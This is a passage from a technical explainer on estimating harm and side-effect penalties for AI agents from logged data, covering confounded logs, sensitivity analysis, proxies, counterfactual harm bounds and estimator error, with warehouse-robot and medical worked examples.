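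RoboFQE failed under two conditions, both likely when the estimate is used as a safety penalty. One was a log that contained only successful demonstrations. Without 25 extra attempts per task by partly trained policies, errors rose to between 19% and 31%, because the regression copied values only from states that led to success. The video simulators also got worse without these attempts. A log from careful robots would similarly contain few failures.

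The other condition was a policy whose actions the log didn't contain. Deng and colleagues added a policy that moved at random and never succeeded, so its true value was 0. RoboFQE estimated its value at between 0.36 and 0.55 on two groups of tasks, at least as high as its estimates for trained policies. On another group, the correlation between estimated and true values across policies fell from 0.93 to 0.54. They conclude that the method is reliable for policies that act much like those in the log, such as successive versions from one training run. Policies that stand idle for a whole shift or refuse corrections act very differently from robots that work and accept corrections.

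The network that classifies attempts as successes or failures adds its own errors. It classified 97.4% of simulated attempts correctly after extra training for those tasks, and 83.3% of real attempts without such training. Those rates are adequate when failures are common. But an accident detector that wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless runs would raise about 26 false alarms in 1,000 runs that contained a single accident.

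Simulators can also get the failures wrong even when they rank policies fairly well by overall success. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five robot policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator and again in seven learned ones. It labelled each failure as a mistake in planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or in execution, such as dropping the right one. The rates of these failures in the learned simulators differed from those in the conventional one by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Rerunning the conventional simulator gave a difference of only 6.1 points, so chance explains little of the gap.

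Most of the seven were also poor at ranking policies by success. Their correlations with the true success rates ran from −0.31 to 0.60, compared with 0.94 for a rerun. The simulator with the 15.9-point error had the highest correlation, 0.60, but it barely predicted the stage of the task at which policies failed, with a correlation of only 0.05.

A penalty depends on the difference between two outcomes, and the learned simulators tended to underestimate such differences. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 95% of comparisons, the learned simulators showed a smaller difference than the true one. For example, one policy always succeeded when a bottle was at an angle of −60° and always failed when the bottle was at −80°. Four of the seven simulators showed the success rate rising between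 these angles, one showed no change, and two showed it falling by 20 points instead of 100.

If a simulator underestimated the loss from pushing the crate in the same proportion, the penalty would fall from 4 shipments to 0.8. The engineers would need a penalty weight above 3.75, instead of above 0.75, to make the robot go around the crate.

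## What if recorded decisions depended on something the data leave out?

Every method described so far can give wrong estimates if the recorded decisions depended on an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcomes. In the earlier example, supervisors ordered waiting mostly on quiet shifts, which lowered the estimated value of waiting from 20 shipments to 18. A confounder can also reverse the estimated ranking of two policies, so that a penalty falls on the safer one.

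### Operators who step in when a case is hard

Suppose human operators watch the warehouse robots carry heavy loads and can take over the controls. Half of the loads are unstable, which makes them hard cases. The operators can see which loads are unstable, but the log doesn't record it.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 50% | 50% |
| Operators intervene | 80% | 20% |
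| Harm with intervention | 40% | 10% |
| Harm without intervention | 60% | 20% |

Intervention reduces harm in both kinds of case. A policy of always intervening would lead to harm in 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% of cases, and a policy of never intervening in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. But hard cases make up 80% of the recorded interventions and only 20% of the other records, so the harm rates in the log are

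with intervention: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%,

without intervention: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

Suppose the engineers train an agent to decide when to request a takeover, and penalise it for any harm above the level expected from never intervening. The correct penalty for always intervening is 0, because doing so lowers harm by 15 percentage points. But the penalty estimated from the log is 6 points, so the agent loses reward for choosing the safer policy.

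Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the recorded and the true effect of an action a in state s as

E[ R | s, a ] = Σ_u E[ R | s, a, u ] · P(u | s, a),

E[ R | s, do(a) ] = Σ_u E[ R | s, a, u ] · P(u | s),

where u is the hidden factor and do(a) means that somebody imposes the action regardless of u. The two lines differ only in the last term. The first averages over the cases in which people chose the action, and the second over all cases.

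A larger log doesn't correct this error. The true extra harm from intervening is −15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7 with 1,000 cases and from 5.8 to 6.2 with a million. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because the fitted model and the weights are wrong for the same reason. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

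When decisions follow one another, an error about one step affects the estimated value of every earlier step. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives an example with an engine that an operator can keep or replace. An unrecorded grade, drawn afresh each period, sets the chance that a kept engine wears out at either 30% or 70%. Past operators kept the engine 25% of the time when that chance was 30% and 75% of the time when it was 70%. In the log, kept engines therefore wear out 60% of the time, although the true figure is 50%. For a policy of replacing only worn engines, that error lowers the estimated value from 5.34 to 4.74. When Rawat added the grade to the log and averaged over both grades in their true proportions, the estimate was 5.36.

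### Which logs have this problem

An agent's own log can avoid the problem because software can store the exact probability of each action. Suppose an earlier agent, and not a human operator, had made the decisions about unstable loads, and its log listed the probability of intervening, 80% or 20%, beside each one. The importance weight of an intervention would then be 1/0.8 = 1.25 in a hard case and 1/0.2 = 5 in an easy one. Without those probabilities, the engineers know only that half of all cases had an intervention, so they give every intervention a weight of 2. Hard cases with an intervention make up 40% of the log and easy ones 10%, so the correct weights give

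0.4 × 1.25 × 40% + 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 25%.

This works even if the log doesn't identify the hard cases. But a model fitted to the same log would still predict 34%, so regression and learned simulators also need the inputs the agent used. If the log contains both the probabilities and the inputs, the agent's choices no longer depend on anything the log leaves out.

Logs of human decisions seldom contain the probability of each action or everything the person observed. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* gives the example of a driver who brakes because of unrecorded road or weather conditions that also affect the chance of an accident. Human overrides create the same problem in an agent's own log. If an operator can replace the agent's action, the agent's stored probability is no longer the probability of the action that was executed. A log can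 also omit part of what the agent observed, for example by storing the positions of crates but not the camera images. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems at technology companies often depend on features that nobody logs.

Penalties that concern correction or shutdown are especially vulnerable to this problem, because people decide when to correct an agent and rarely write down everything that prompted them to do so.

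### Reporting a range

If a hidden factor could influence decisions without limit, we could learn little from the log about the true effect of an action. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit, called Γ (gamma), and finds every value of the effect that is consistent with both the log and the limit. The result is a range that doesn't shrink to a point even with unlimited data, which is called partial identification.

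Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of odds, which are the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given s and u) / (odds of the action given s alone) ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means the hidden factor had no influence. The operators' odds of intervening are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in hard cases, 1/4 in easy cases and 1 overall, so the example has Γ = 4. Namkoong and colleagues instead compare the odds under two values of the hidden factor, which gives Γ = 4/(1/4) = 16 for the same example.

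The range is easy to calculate for the single decision in the example. On Kallus and Zhou's scale, the correct weight of each intervention lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the weights must average 2. The possible rate of harm is highest when the harmful cases get the largest weights and lowest when the harmless cases do. The same calculation works for the cases without an intervention.

| Γ | Harm if operators always intervene | Harm if they never intervene |
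|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 28% |
| 1.2 | 31.2% to 37.4% | 25.7% to 30.8% |
| 2 | 25.5% to 50.5% | 21.0% to 42.0% |
| 4 | 21.3% to 58.8% | 17.5% to 55.0% |

At Γ = 4, both ranges contain the true values, 25% and 40%. At Γ = 2, the range for always intervening narrowly misses 25%, because the engineers assumed less hidden influence than there was.

The log can't determine Γ, and Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the experts who made the decisions. It can also help to ask how large Γ would have to be to overturn a conclusion, a threshold called the design sensitivity. Here the two ranges start to overlap at Γ = 1.21, so a hidden factor that raised the chance of intervening from 50% to 55% would be enough to cast doubt on the ranking. Engineers who know that operators react strongly to unstable loads would discard the 6-point penalty, but they wouldn't know what to replace it with,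 because at Γ = 4 the penalty for always intervening could be anything from 0 to 41 points.

### Many confounded decisions, or only one

Namkoong and colleagues illustrate what happens over many decisions with a problem in which actions have no effect. A hidden coin flip sets the outcome to 1 for heads or 0 for tails, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The coin also slightly influences each recorded action. With Γ = 1.5 on their scale, the chance of choosing action A at each decision is 55% after heads and 45% after tails.

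After ten decisions, records that contain only action A are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to come from heads as from tails. The estimated value of always choosing A is therefore 88%, and that of always choosing the other action is 12%. Even with unlimited data, the odds of a good outcome would appear to be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as high under one policy as under the other, although the two policies are equally good.

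A range that allows for such errors has to be very wide. The correct weight can differ from the calculated one by a factor of up to Γ in either direction at each decision, and so by up to Γ^T over T decisions. With Γ = 1.5 and ten decisions, an estimated 1% risk of harm could be anything from 0.02% to 58%. For a 50-step inaction rollout with the same Γ, the factor is about 640 million. To keep it below 2, engineers would have to be sure that hidden variables changed the odds by no more than 1.4% at each step. This simple range ignores the condition that the weights must average 1. Kallus and Zhou explain that adding this condition makes the calculation much harder, and they expect limits set separately for each step to be too conservative for practical use.

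The range is much narrower if only one decision, at a known time, depended on something the data leave out. The estimate can then be off by at most a factor of Γ, however long the record is, so the 1% risk lies between 0.67% and 1.5%. This assumption suits logs in which an operator decides once whether to take over and a fixed procedure follows, but not logs in which operators watch a robot all day and step in whenever they become uneasy.

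When only one decision is confounded, Namkoong and colleagues can also improve on multiplying and dividing by Γ. The log contains the outcomes of the cases that received the action, so the only unknowns are the outcomes the other cases would have had if they had received it. Their method finds a worst-case average for these unknown outcomes with a regression that weights results below the fitted value Γ times as heavily as results above it. For example, if half of the recorded results are 1 and half are 0, Γ = 3 lowers the fitted value from 0.5 to 0.25.

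The improvement can determine whether the range is useful. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Namkoong and colleagues let a hidden factor influence the first decision with Γ = 5. The regression method correctly favoured early antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple range did so only up to 1.75. The simulated treatments involved at most five decisions. Beyond about ten, the coverage problem returned because too few records resembled the policies being evaluated. Namkoong and colleagues also leave open how to calculate such ranges when two to five decisions are confounded.

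### Hidden factors that actions don't change

Kallus and Zhou weight states instead of trajectories, so the uncertainty doesn't multiply over steps. In the method of Liu, Tang and colleagues, the correct state ratios satisfy a balance condition that contains the behaviour policy's action probabilities. An unobserved confounder makes those probabilities uncertain, and Γ limits that uncertainty. Kallus and Zhou search over all state ratios that satisfy the balance condition for some permitted probabilities, and report the lowest and highest policy values those ratios give.

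They prove that this range is sharp, meaning that for every value inside it, some process consistent with the log and the assumptions has that value. Nobody can narrow the range without adding data or assumptions. The range also applies to an infinite horizon.

In exchange, the method requires the hidden factor to be "memoryless", which roughly means that past actions don't influence it. The factor can be a permanent trait, such as a patient's social circumstances, or something that changes independently at each step, such as a gust of wind. The crate tilted by an earlier nudge violates this requirement if the log omits the tilt, because the robot's own action caused it. The method also has trouble with irreversible damage, as do other methods that weight states.

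Kallus and Zhou tested the method on very small problems. In a random walk between two states, the recorded policy chose an action 25% or 75% of the time depending on a hidden factor. With Γ = 3, the correct limit, the estimated range contained the true value of 1.5 in every version they tried. In a three-by-three grid with unrecorded wind, the ends of the estimated range stabilized as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps. They used an approximate search because the computation needed for an exact answer grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. They leave infinite state spaces for future work.

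### Recorded traces of the hidden factor

A log that omits the hidden factor may still contain proxies, which are variables the factor influenced. With suitable proxies, engineers can estimate a single value instead of a range.

Suppose each robot has a tilt sensor that triggers for 80% of unstable loads and 20% of stable ones, and the operators never see its reading. If the engineers treat the sensor as a perfect indicator of hard cases, they calculate harm separately for loads that triggered the sensor and loads that didn't, then average the results. They get 31.6% for always intervening and 31.2% for never intervening. This reduces the bias but still wrongly ranks never intervening as less harmful.

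A second proxy makes a full correction possible. Suppose the packers also leave a note on 80% of unstable loads and 20% of stable ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's. The log then contains these rates among the recorded interventions.

| | Sensor triggered | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Loads with a note | 76% | 38% |
| Loads without a note | 50% | 25% |

In both rows, the harm rate is half the sensor rate. The engineers can therefore count 50% harm for each load that triggered the sensor and 0% for each load that did not. This rule is called a bridge function. The sensor triggers for half of all loads, so the estimated harm from always intervening is 0.5 × 50% = 25%, which is correct. The same steps give 40% for never intervening.

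The engineers never learned which loads were unstable, but their method relied on strong assumptions. The operators' decisions must not affect the sensor reading, the packers' notes must not directly affect harm, and the two proxies must not share errors. The proxies must also be informative enough. If the sensor triggered for 55% of unstable loads and 45% of stable ones, the rule would have to count 175% harm each time the sensor triggered and −125% each time it didn't, and these large values would magnify small sampling errors. If loads came in three hidden kinds instead of two, a sensor with only two possible readings would generally not be enough.

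*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) applies this idea to sequences of decisions, using earlier and later observations as the proxies. According to Kallus and Zhou, this method in effect requires a proxy for every unobserved confounder. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) relaxes this requirement by allowing the log to contain part of the relevant state, so the proxies only have to capture the rest. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy method earned 65% more reward than a standard method on small confounded test problems.

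Engineers can also use an instrument, which is something that influences the action and affects the outcome only through the action. If a random rota assigns cautious operators to some shifts and relaxed ones to others, the rota changes how often operators intervene without changing the loads. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines instruments and proxies from several datasets, for cases where no single dataset is enough. All these methods replace the assumption that nothing is hidden with assumptions about how the recorded variables relate to what is hidden, and the log can't fully confirm those either.

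### Learning for the worst case from video games

Most research on reinforcement learning ignores hidden confounders, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address them in settings where the state is an image, and they don't require a Γ. Their method, Causal DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values. It learns a lower bound on the best achievable value:

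Q(s, a) = P(a | s) · [ recorded reward + γ · value of the recorded next state ] + P(not a | s) · [ lowest possible reward + γ · value of the worst next state ].

The first part covers the cases in which the recorded decision-maker took action a. The second covers all other cases, on the assumption that a would have had the worst possible outcome.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 Atari video games. A trained agent that could see the whole screen supplied the recorded play, while the learner saw the screen with some areas masked. In *Pong*, the trained agent tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so with the opponent masked, central shots looked better than they were.

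On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the trained agent's score, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 after a million steps and beat the trained agent in seven games. An ordinary DQN that learned from the same kind of recorded play averaged 0.10. Another DQN that played the masked games itself averaged 0.13, and DQNs trained this way usually began to improve only after about three million steps.

These results are less encouraging for a penalty than for playing games. The masked areas in *Pong* were not needed to win, so a cautious policy that ignored them could still play perfectly. A penalty also needs accurate value estimates, but the tests measured how well the learned policies played. In the intervention example, the worst-case harm is 0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 100% = 67% for always intervening and 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 100% = 64% for never intervening. Both are valid upper limits, but an agent that picks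 the policy with the lower limit would still make the wrong choice and never intervene. It would make the same mistake using the upper ends of the ranges calculated with Γ, at every Γ in the table above.

### Variables missing only at run time

Sometimes the log is complete, but the agent will lack some of the logged variables when it acts because of cost, delay, privacy or law. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) warn against a common response, deleting those variables from the log to match the agent's inputs. If the variables influenced the recorded decisions, deleting them creates an unobserved confounder.

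Their correction keeps the full log and uses the weight

π(a | X) / μ(a | X, U),

where X stands for the variables the agent will have and U for those it will lack. The numerator describes what the agent will do with its limited information, and the denominator describes how the recorded decision-makers behaved with all of theirs. If the warehouse log identified unstable loads but the new robots couldn't detect them, the weights for always intervening would be 1.25 and 5, and the estimate would be 25%. After deleting the variable, the engineers would be back to a weight of 2 and an estimate of 34%.

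Kim and colleagues combine these weights with fitted Q-values in a doubly robust estimator. They tested it on 8,000 simulated cases with five decisions each. The agent lacked three of the 23 variables. As those three variables gained influence over the recorded decisions, the method that deleted them learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The corrected method stayed close to one that had all the variables at run time.

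In a second test, on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the correction made little difference to the learned policies. Giving the agent one of the missing variables, the disease subtype, raised the value of its policy by about 6 points, while the other five variables added almost nothing. In the intervention example, by contrast, detecting unstable loads at run time would not improve the best policy, because intervening reduces harm for every load. But if the log doesn't record which loads were unstable, that policy looks like the more harmful one.

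## Can harm to a particular person be estimated at all?

Randomising the actions stops hidden causes from influencing which action each person receives, but each person still receives only one action, as with the two recommenders. A penalty for making individual people worse off also depends on what the other action would have done to the same person, which no experiment shows.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

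*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

Treatment 1 doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural ability to recover, they make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

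Richens and colleagues define the harm of action a, in context x and after outcome y, by comparison with a default action ā:

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{ 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) }.

Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default, and U measures how good an outcome is for that person. Suppose the default is no treatment, recovery has a value of 1 and death has a value of 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 would have had a 0.5 probability of recovering untreated, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.

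The warehouse penalty compared two averages, so gains on some shifts could cancel losses on others. This definition prevents that by comparing outcomes for each person before averaging. Richens and colleagues show that the difference between the averages equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Their objective, U − λh, gives extra weight to the harm. At λ = 2, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.6 and no treatment scores 0.5.

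Whether an action causes harm depends on the default it is compared with. A doctor who withholds treatment 1 causes harm if the default is the treatment that guidelines require, but not if the default is no treatment.

### What recovery rates reveal about harm

Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients recover without a treatment and 80% recover with it. Let q be the share who would recover only without it. Given q, the two recovery rates determine the shares who would recover only with the treatment, in both cases, or in neither.

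| | Would recover if treated | Would die if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover if untreated | 50% − q | q |
| Would die if untreated | 30% + q | 20% − q |

No group can be smaller than zero, so q lies between 0 and 20%. For recovery rates p₀ without treatment and p₁ with it, the general limits are

max{ 0, p₀ − p₁ } ≤ q ≤ min{ p₀, 1 − p₁ }.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these limits are sharp, so a larger trial would not bring them closer together. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that the gap exists because a trial shows the distribution of outcomes in each group, but not which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same person.

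At λ = 2, the penalty for treating is therefore between 0 and 0.4, which puts the total score for treating between 0.4 and 0.8. Not treating scores 0.5, so the trial results aren't enough to determine whether the agent should treat. They would be enough at any λ below 1.5, because treating then scores higher even in the worst case.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit as the penalty when nobody knows the true harm. This guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its designers intended. But the upper limit is 20% for both of their treatments, so at λ = 2 the agent would also withhold treatment 1, which harms nobody and saves 30 of every 100 patients.

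Information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a test divides them into two equal groups, and untreated recovery is 90% in one and 10% in the other. If 80% of each group recover after treatment 2, the share harmed is between 10% and 20% in the first group and between 0 and 10% in the second, so between 5% and 15% of all patients are harmed. A perfect test would identify everyone who recovers without treatment, and the share harmed would then be exactly 10%. Kallus shows that data determine this share only if, in almost every group where the two policies differ, the outcome under at least one action is certain. A weaker test may not narrow the range at all. If untreated recovery is 80% in one group and 20% in the other, the range for treatment 2 is still 0 to 20%.

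### Assumptions that narrow the range

If a person's two outcomes are independent, the share harmed is p₀ × (1 − p₁) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) make a weaker assumption, under which 10% is an upper limit. They assume that people who would do well under one action are at least as likely as others to do well under the alternative. They argue that this is often reasonable in medicine because a patient's general health affects both outcomes. The assumption would fail for a drug that provoked a fatal reaction mainly in people with strong immune systems, if those people were also the ones who would recover without it.

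Their no-harm criterion forbids treating anyone who would do better untreated. Since nobody can identify those people with certainty, the method learns a policy while limiting the estimated upper bound on the share of people harmed. They contrast a policy that helps 50% of patients and harms 30% with one that helps 15% and harms nobody. The first policy has the higher average benefit, at 20 percentage points compared with 15.

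Monotonicity, a stronger assumption, requires that an action that is better on average never makes anyone worse off. The share harmed is then max{0, p₀ − p₁}, which is 0 in the example. This assumes away the individual harm that the penalty was meant to address.

| Assumption | Share harmed | Penalty at λ = 2 | Total for treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 20% | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Outcomes not negatively correlated | 0 to 10% | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
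| Outcomes independent | 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Monotonicity | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every row is consistent with the same trial data. Data can sometimes refute an assumption. For example, if a treatment that works on average raises the death rate in some subgroup, that contradicts monotonicity. But no amount of data can confirm such an assumption when each person's outcome is observed either with the treatment or without it, never both.

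### Replaying one person's history

A structural causal model goes further and gives an answer for each person. It represents every outcome as a fixed function of its causes and unobserved random influences, called noise. To work out what would have happened under a different action, engineers infer which noise could have produced the recorded outcome, then recalculate with the new action and the same noise. They can repeat this at every step of a trajectory.

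Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply this to decisions with several possible outcomes. Each outcome j gets a score,

log p_j + g_j,

where p_j is its probability under the chosen action and g_j is a random number from a Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. Under a different action the probabilities change and the random numbers stay the same. The recorded outcome can then give way to another only if the other's probability has risen relative to its own.

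With two outcomes, this rule implies monotonicity. Patients given treatment 2 have a 20% chance of dying and an 80% chance of recovering. Without treatment, both chances are 50%. Death is relatively more likely without treatment, so the model implies that a patient who dies after treatment 2 would have died anyway. It gives a harm of 0 for both treatments, although treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

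Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish their Gumbel-max model from others with the same probabilities. They illustrate this with a common way of drawing one of four outcomes. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the outcomes' probabilities, then picks a random point. The order of the segments doesn't affect the probabilities, so the data fit every order equally well. But in their example, swapping the last two segments changes what would have happened under another action from the third outcome to the fourth. The Gumbel-max model rules out the third outcome because its probability had fallen, which makes that answer seem unreasonable.

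The same difficulty affects simulators. Engineers can rerun a simulation with the same random numbers and a different action to see exactly what would have happened in the simulator. The result is correct for a real person only if chance affects outcomes in the simulator the same way it does in the world, and matching the world's probabilities doesn't guarantee that.

Errors in the probabilities also make the estimates less reliable. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag fitted a model to 1,000 patient records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. Counterfactual estimation, ordinary simulation from the fitted model and weighted importance sampling all rated a new policy above the one that had produced the records, although the new policy was worse.

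The individual trajectories were still useful for finding the fault. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one of these predicted trajectories, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag propose using the method to select cases like these for experts to review, which requires much less accuracy than a penalty does.

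### Subtracting estimated harm before learning

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies its harm penalty to the records themselves, replacing each recorded outcome Y with

Y − β · HR(x; a, a′),

where β is the penalty weight and HR, the harm rate, is the probability that action a gives this person a worse outcome than the reference action a′. It then runs fitted Q iteration, the version of fitted Q evaluation that searches for the best policy, on the altered data.

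To calculate the harm rate, the method assumes that the two outcomes follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ:

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) ).

Here r and r′ are the means of the outcomes under a and a′, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of those outcomes, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Records can supply everything except ρ, because nobody observes both outcomes for one person. The paper recommends trying a range of values for ρ.

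The choice of ρ can change which action scores higher. Suppose a averages 6 and a′ averages 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% at ρ = 0, 13% at ρ = 0.9 and 0 at ρ = 1. With β = 5, the penalties are 1.8, 0.7 and 0. Before the penalty, a scores 1 more than a′, so after it a scores lower at ρ = 0 and higher at the other two values.

The method also assumes the Markov property, no unobserved confounders, good coverage, and values that are a weighted sum of known features and satisfy the completeness condition. Under these assumptions, the shortfall of the learned policy has a bound with three parts:

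- the error in the estimated harm rate, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)²;
- the regression error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n records but contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³;
- the error from stopping after K rounds, which shrinks as γ^K.

At γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000 in the first part and a million in the second. More records reduce the error in the harm rate only if the assumed ρ is correct. Otherwise, the estimate converges on the wrong rate. Another bound, which covers only the excess harm, can shrink more slowly than the shortfall if the two best actions are often nearly tied.

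Like the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the harm rate also misses delayed damage, because it covers only the immediate outcome of each action.

The paper tested the method on 8,916 synthetic records of HIV patients. The ordinary policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5, the penalised policy had an average outcome of 5.11 with 8.1% harm at ρ = 0, and 5.25 with 11.3% harm at ρ = 1. These reductions in harm are substantial, but the harm rates are estimates that depend on the assumed joint distribution. The ordinary policy's reported harm is also the same at every ρ, although the formula would normally make it vary, so the comparison is little help in judging how uncertain the harm itself is.

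### What a language-model agent would have done

For agents built on language models, researchers have mostly asked what the agent would have done in another situation. Earlier methods did this by applying the Gumbel-max model to each token. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods favour repeating the recorded tokens even when their meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 now means facing the animal. A token-level method makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its original choice was cautious.

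The method describes the action by a broader feature, such as caution. It infers the noise behind the recorded feature, works out the feature's probabilities in the new scene, and chooses among the actions that match. If the probability of caution is 90% and the agent would normally pick the two cautious options equally often, each of them gets 45% and facing the lion gets 10%.

In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this method preserved the meaning of the original action better than the token-level method did. Pona and colleagues also prove that averaging over the noise returns the model's ordinary action probabilities. This is a sensible requirement, but it means those probabilities can't be used to check whether an individual answer is right. The answer also depends on which feature someone chose, since a description based on caution and one based on honesty could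 lead to different actions. Calculating a harm penalty would still require knowing what each action would have done to the person affected.

### Penalising average loss instead

The alternative is to penalise only what averages can determine. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that, assuming good coverage and no hidden causes, data can rank all policies by a loss if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome, plus a term that doesn't depend on the decision. A loss that penalises individual harm is not additive, because such harm depends on two potential outcomes together, recovery without treatment and death with it.

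With two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the outcome of the action taken. With three or more actions, some additive losses rank policies in ways that no ordinary loss can. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant. Suppose 70% of defendants would commit no crime if released, and each unnecessary detention carries a penalty r. Detaining everyone then has an average penalty of 0.7r, which can be calculated from the outcomes of release alone. A penalty for crimes that occur after release but that supervision would have prevented depends on both outcomes for the same defendant, so data can't determine it.

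Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that averages are enough to detect harm. They respond to an example from Mueller and Pearl in which a drug lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points in a trial, but combining the trial with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that 21% of men would die with the drug and survive without it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that counterfactual reasoning is vital. Sarvet and Stensrud detect the same harm with averages by separating men who would have chosen the drug from those who wouldn't. The drug lowers deaths by 70 points in the first group and raises them by 70 in the second.

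They prove that this agreement holds in general. Whenever such data establish that some individuals were harmed, an average also gets worse, either in the whole population or in one of these two groups. This is a strong argument for penalising average loss separately in each group that engineers can distinguish, but it doesn't cover harm that is consistent with the data but not proved by them.

In Richens and colleagues' example, the average-loss penalty is max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0 for both treatments, so the agent has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Designers who know about the allergy could add a penalty for deaths after treatment 2. But Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on context, actions and actual outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the world. If a new formula caused no allergic reactions but failed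 to cure 20% of patients, all of whom would have died untreated, the recovery rate would still be 80%, but the added penalty would now apply to a harmless drug. An agent that penalised counterfactual harm could adjust only if its causal model included the change, which it could not infer from the recovery rates.

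## How wrong are the estimates when the true answer is known?

To measure the error of an estimate, researchers need the true value. They usually test estimators in a simulator, where they can run the target policy thousands of times. Occasionally they use real logs from a company that ran both the target policy and the policy that supplied the data for the estimate. The results depend on what counts as a good estimate, and choosing the best policy requires less accurate estimates than calculating a penalty does.

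### Ranking, size and intervals

An estimator may rank policies correctly, estimate each policy's value accurately, or give intervals that contain the true value as often as they should. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

In the warehouse, pushing leads to 16 shipments, while waiting and going round both lead to 20. An estimator that halved every value would give 8 and 10, which are in the right order, so anyone choosing the policy with the most shipments would still choose correctly. But the penalty for pushing would fall from 4 to 2, and at λ = 1 the robot would push. An estimator that added 5 to every value would give 21 and 25, and the penalty would still be 4. Estimating this penalty correctly therefore requires an accurate difference between the two values, even if the values themselves are wrong.

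Attainable utility preservation has the opposite weakness because it divides by the values of doing nothing. Halving every Q-value doesn't change the penalty. But in the earlier example with three auxiliary rewards, adding 5 to each Q-value raises the scale from 20 to 35, which lowers the penalty. At λ = 10, pushing then totals 5.1 and going round totals 4.4, so the robot pushes.

The direction of an error matters too. Underestimating the value of waiting by 2 and overestimating it by 2 both give a squared error of 4, but only the underestimate makes the robot push. The overestimate raises the penalties for pushing and going round equally, so the robot still goes round.

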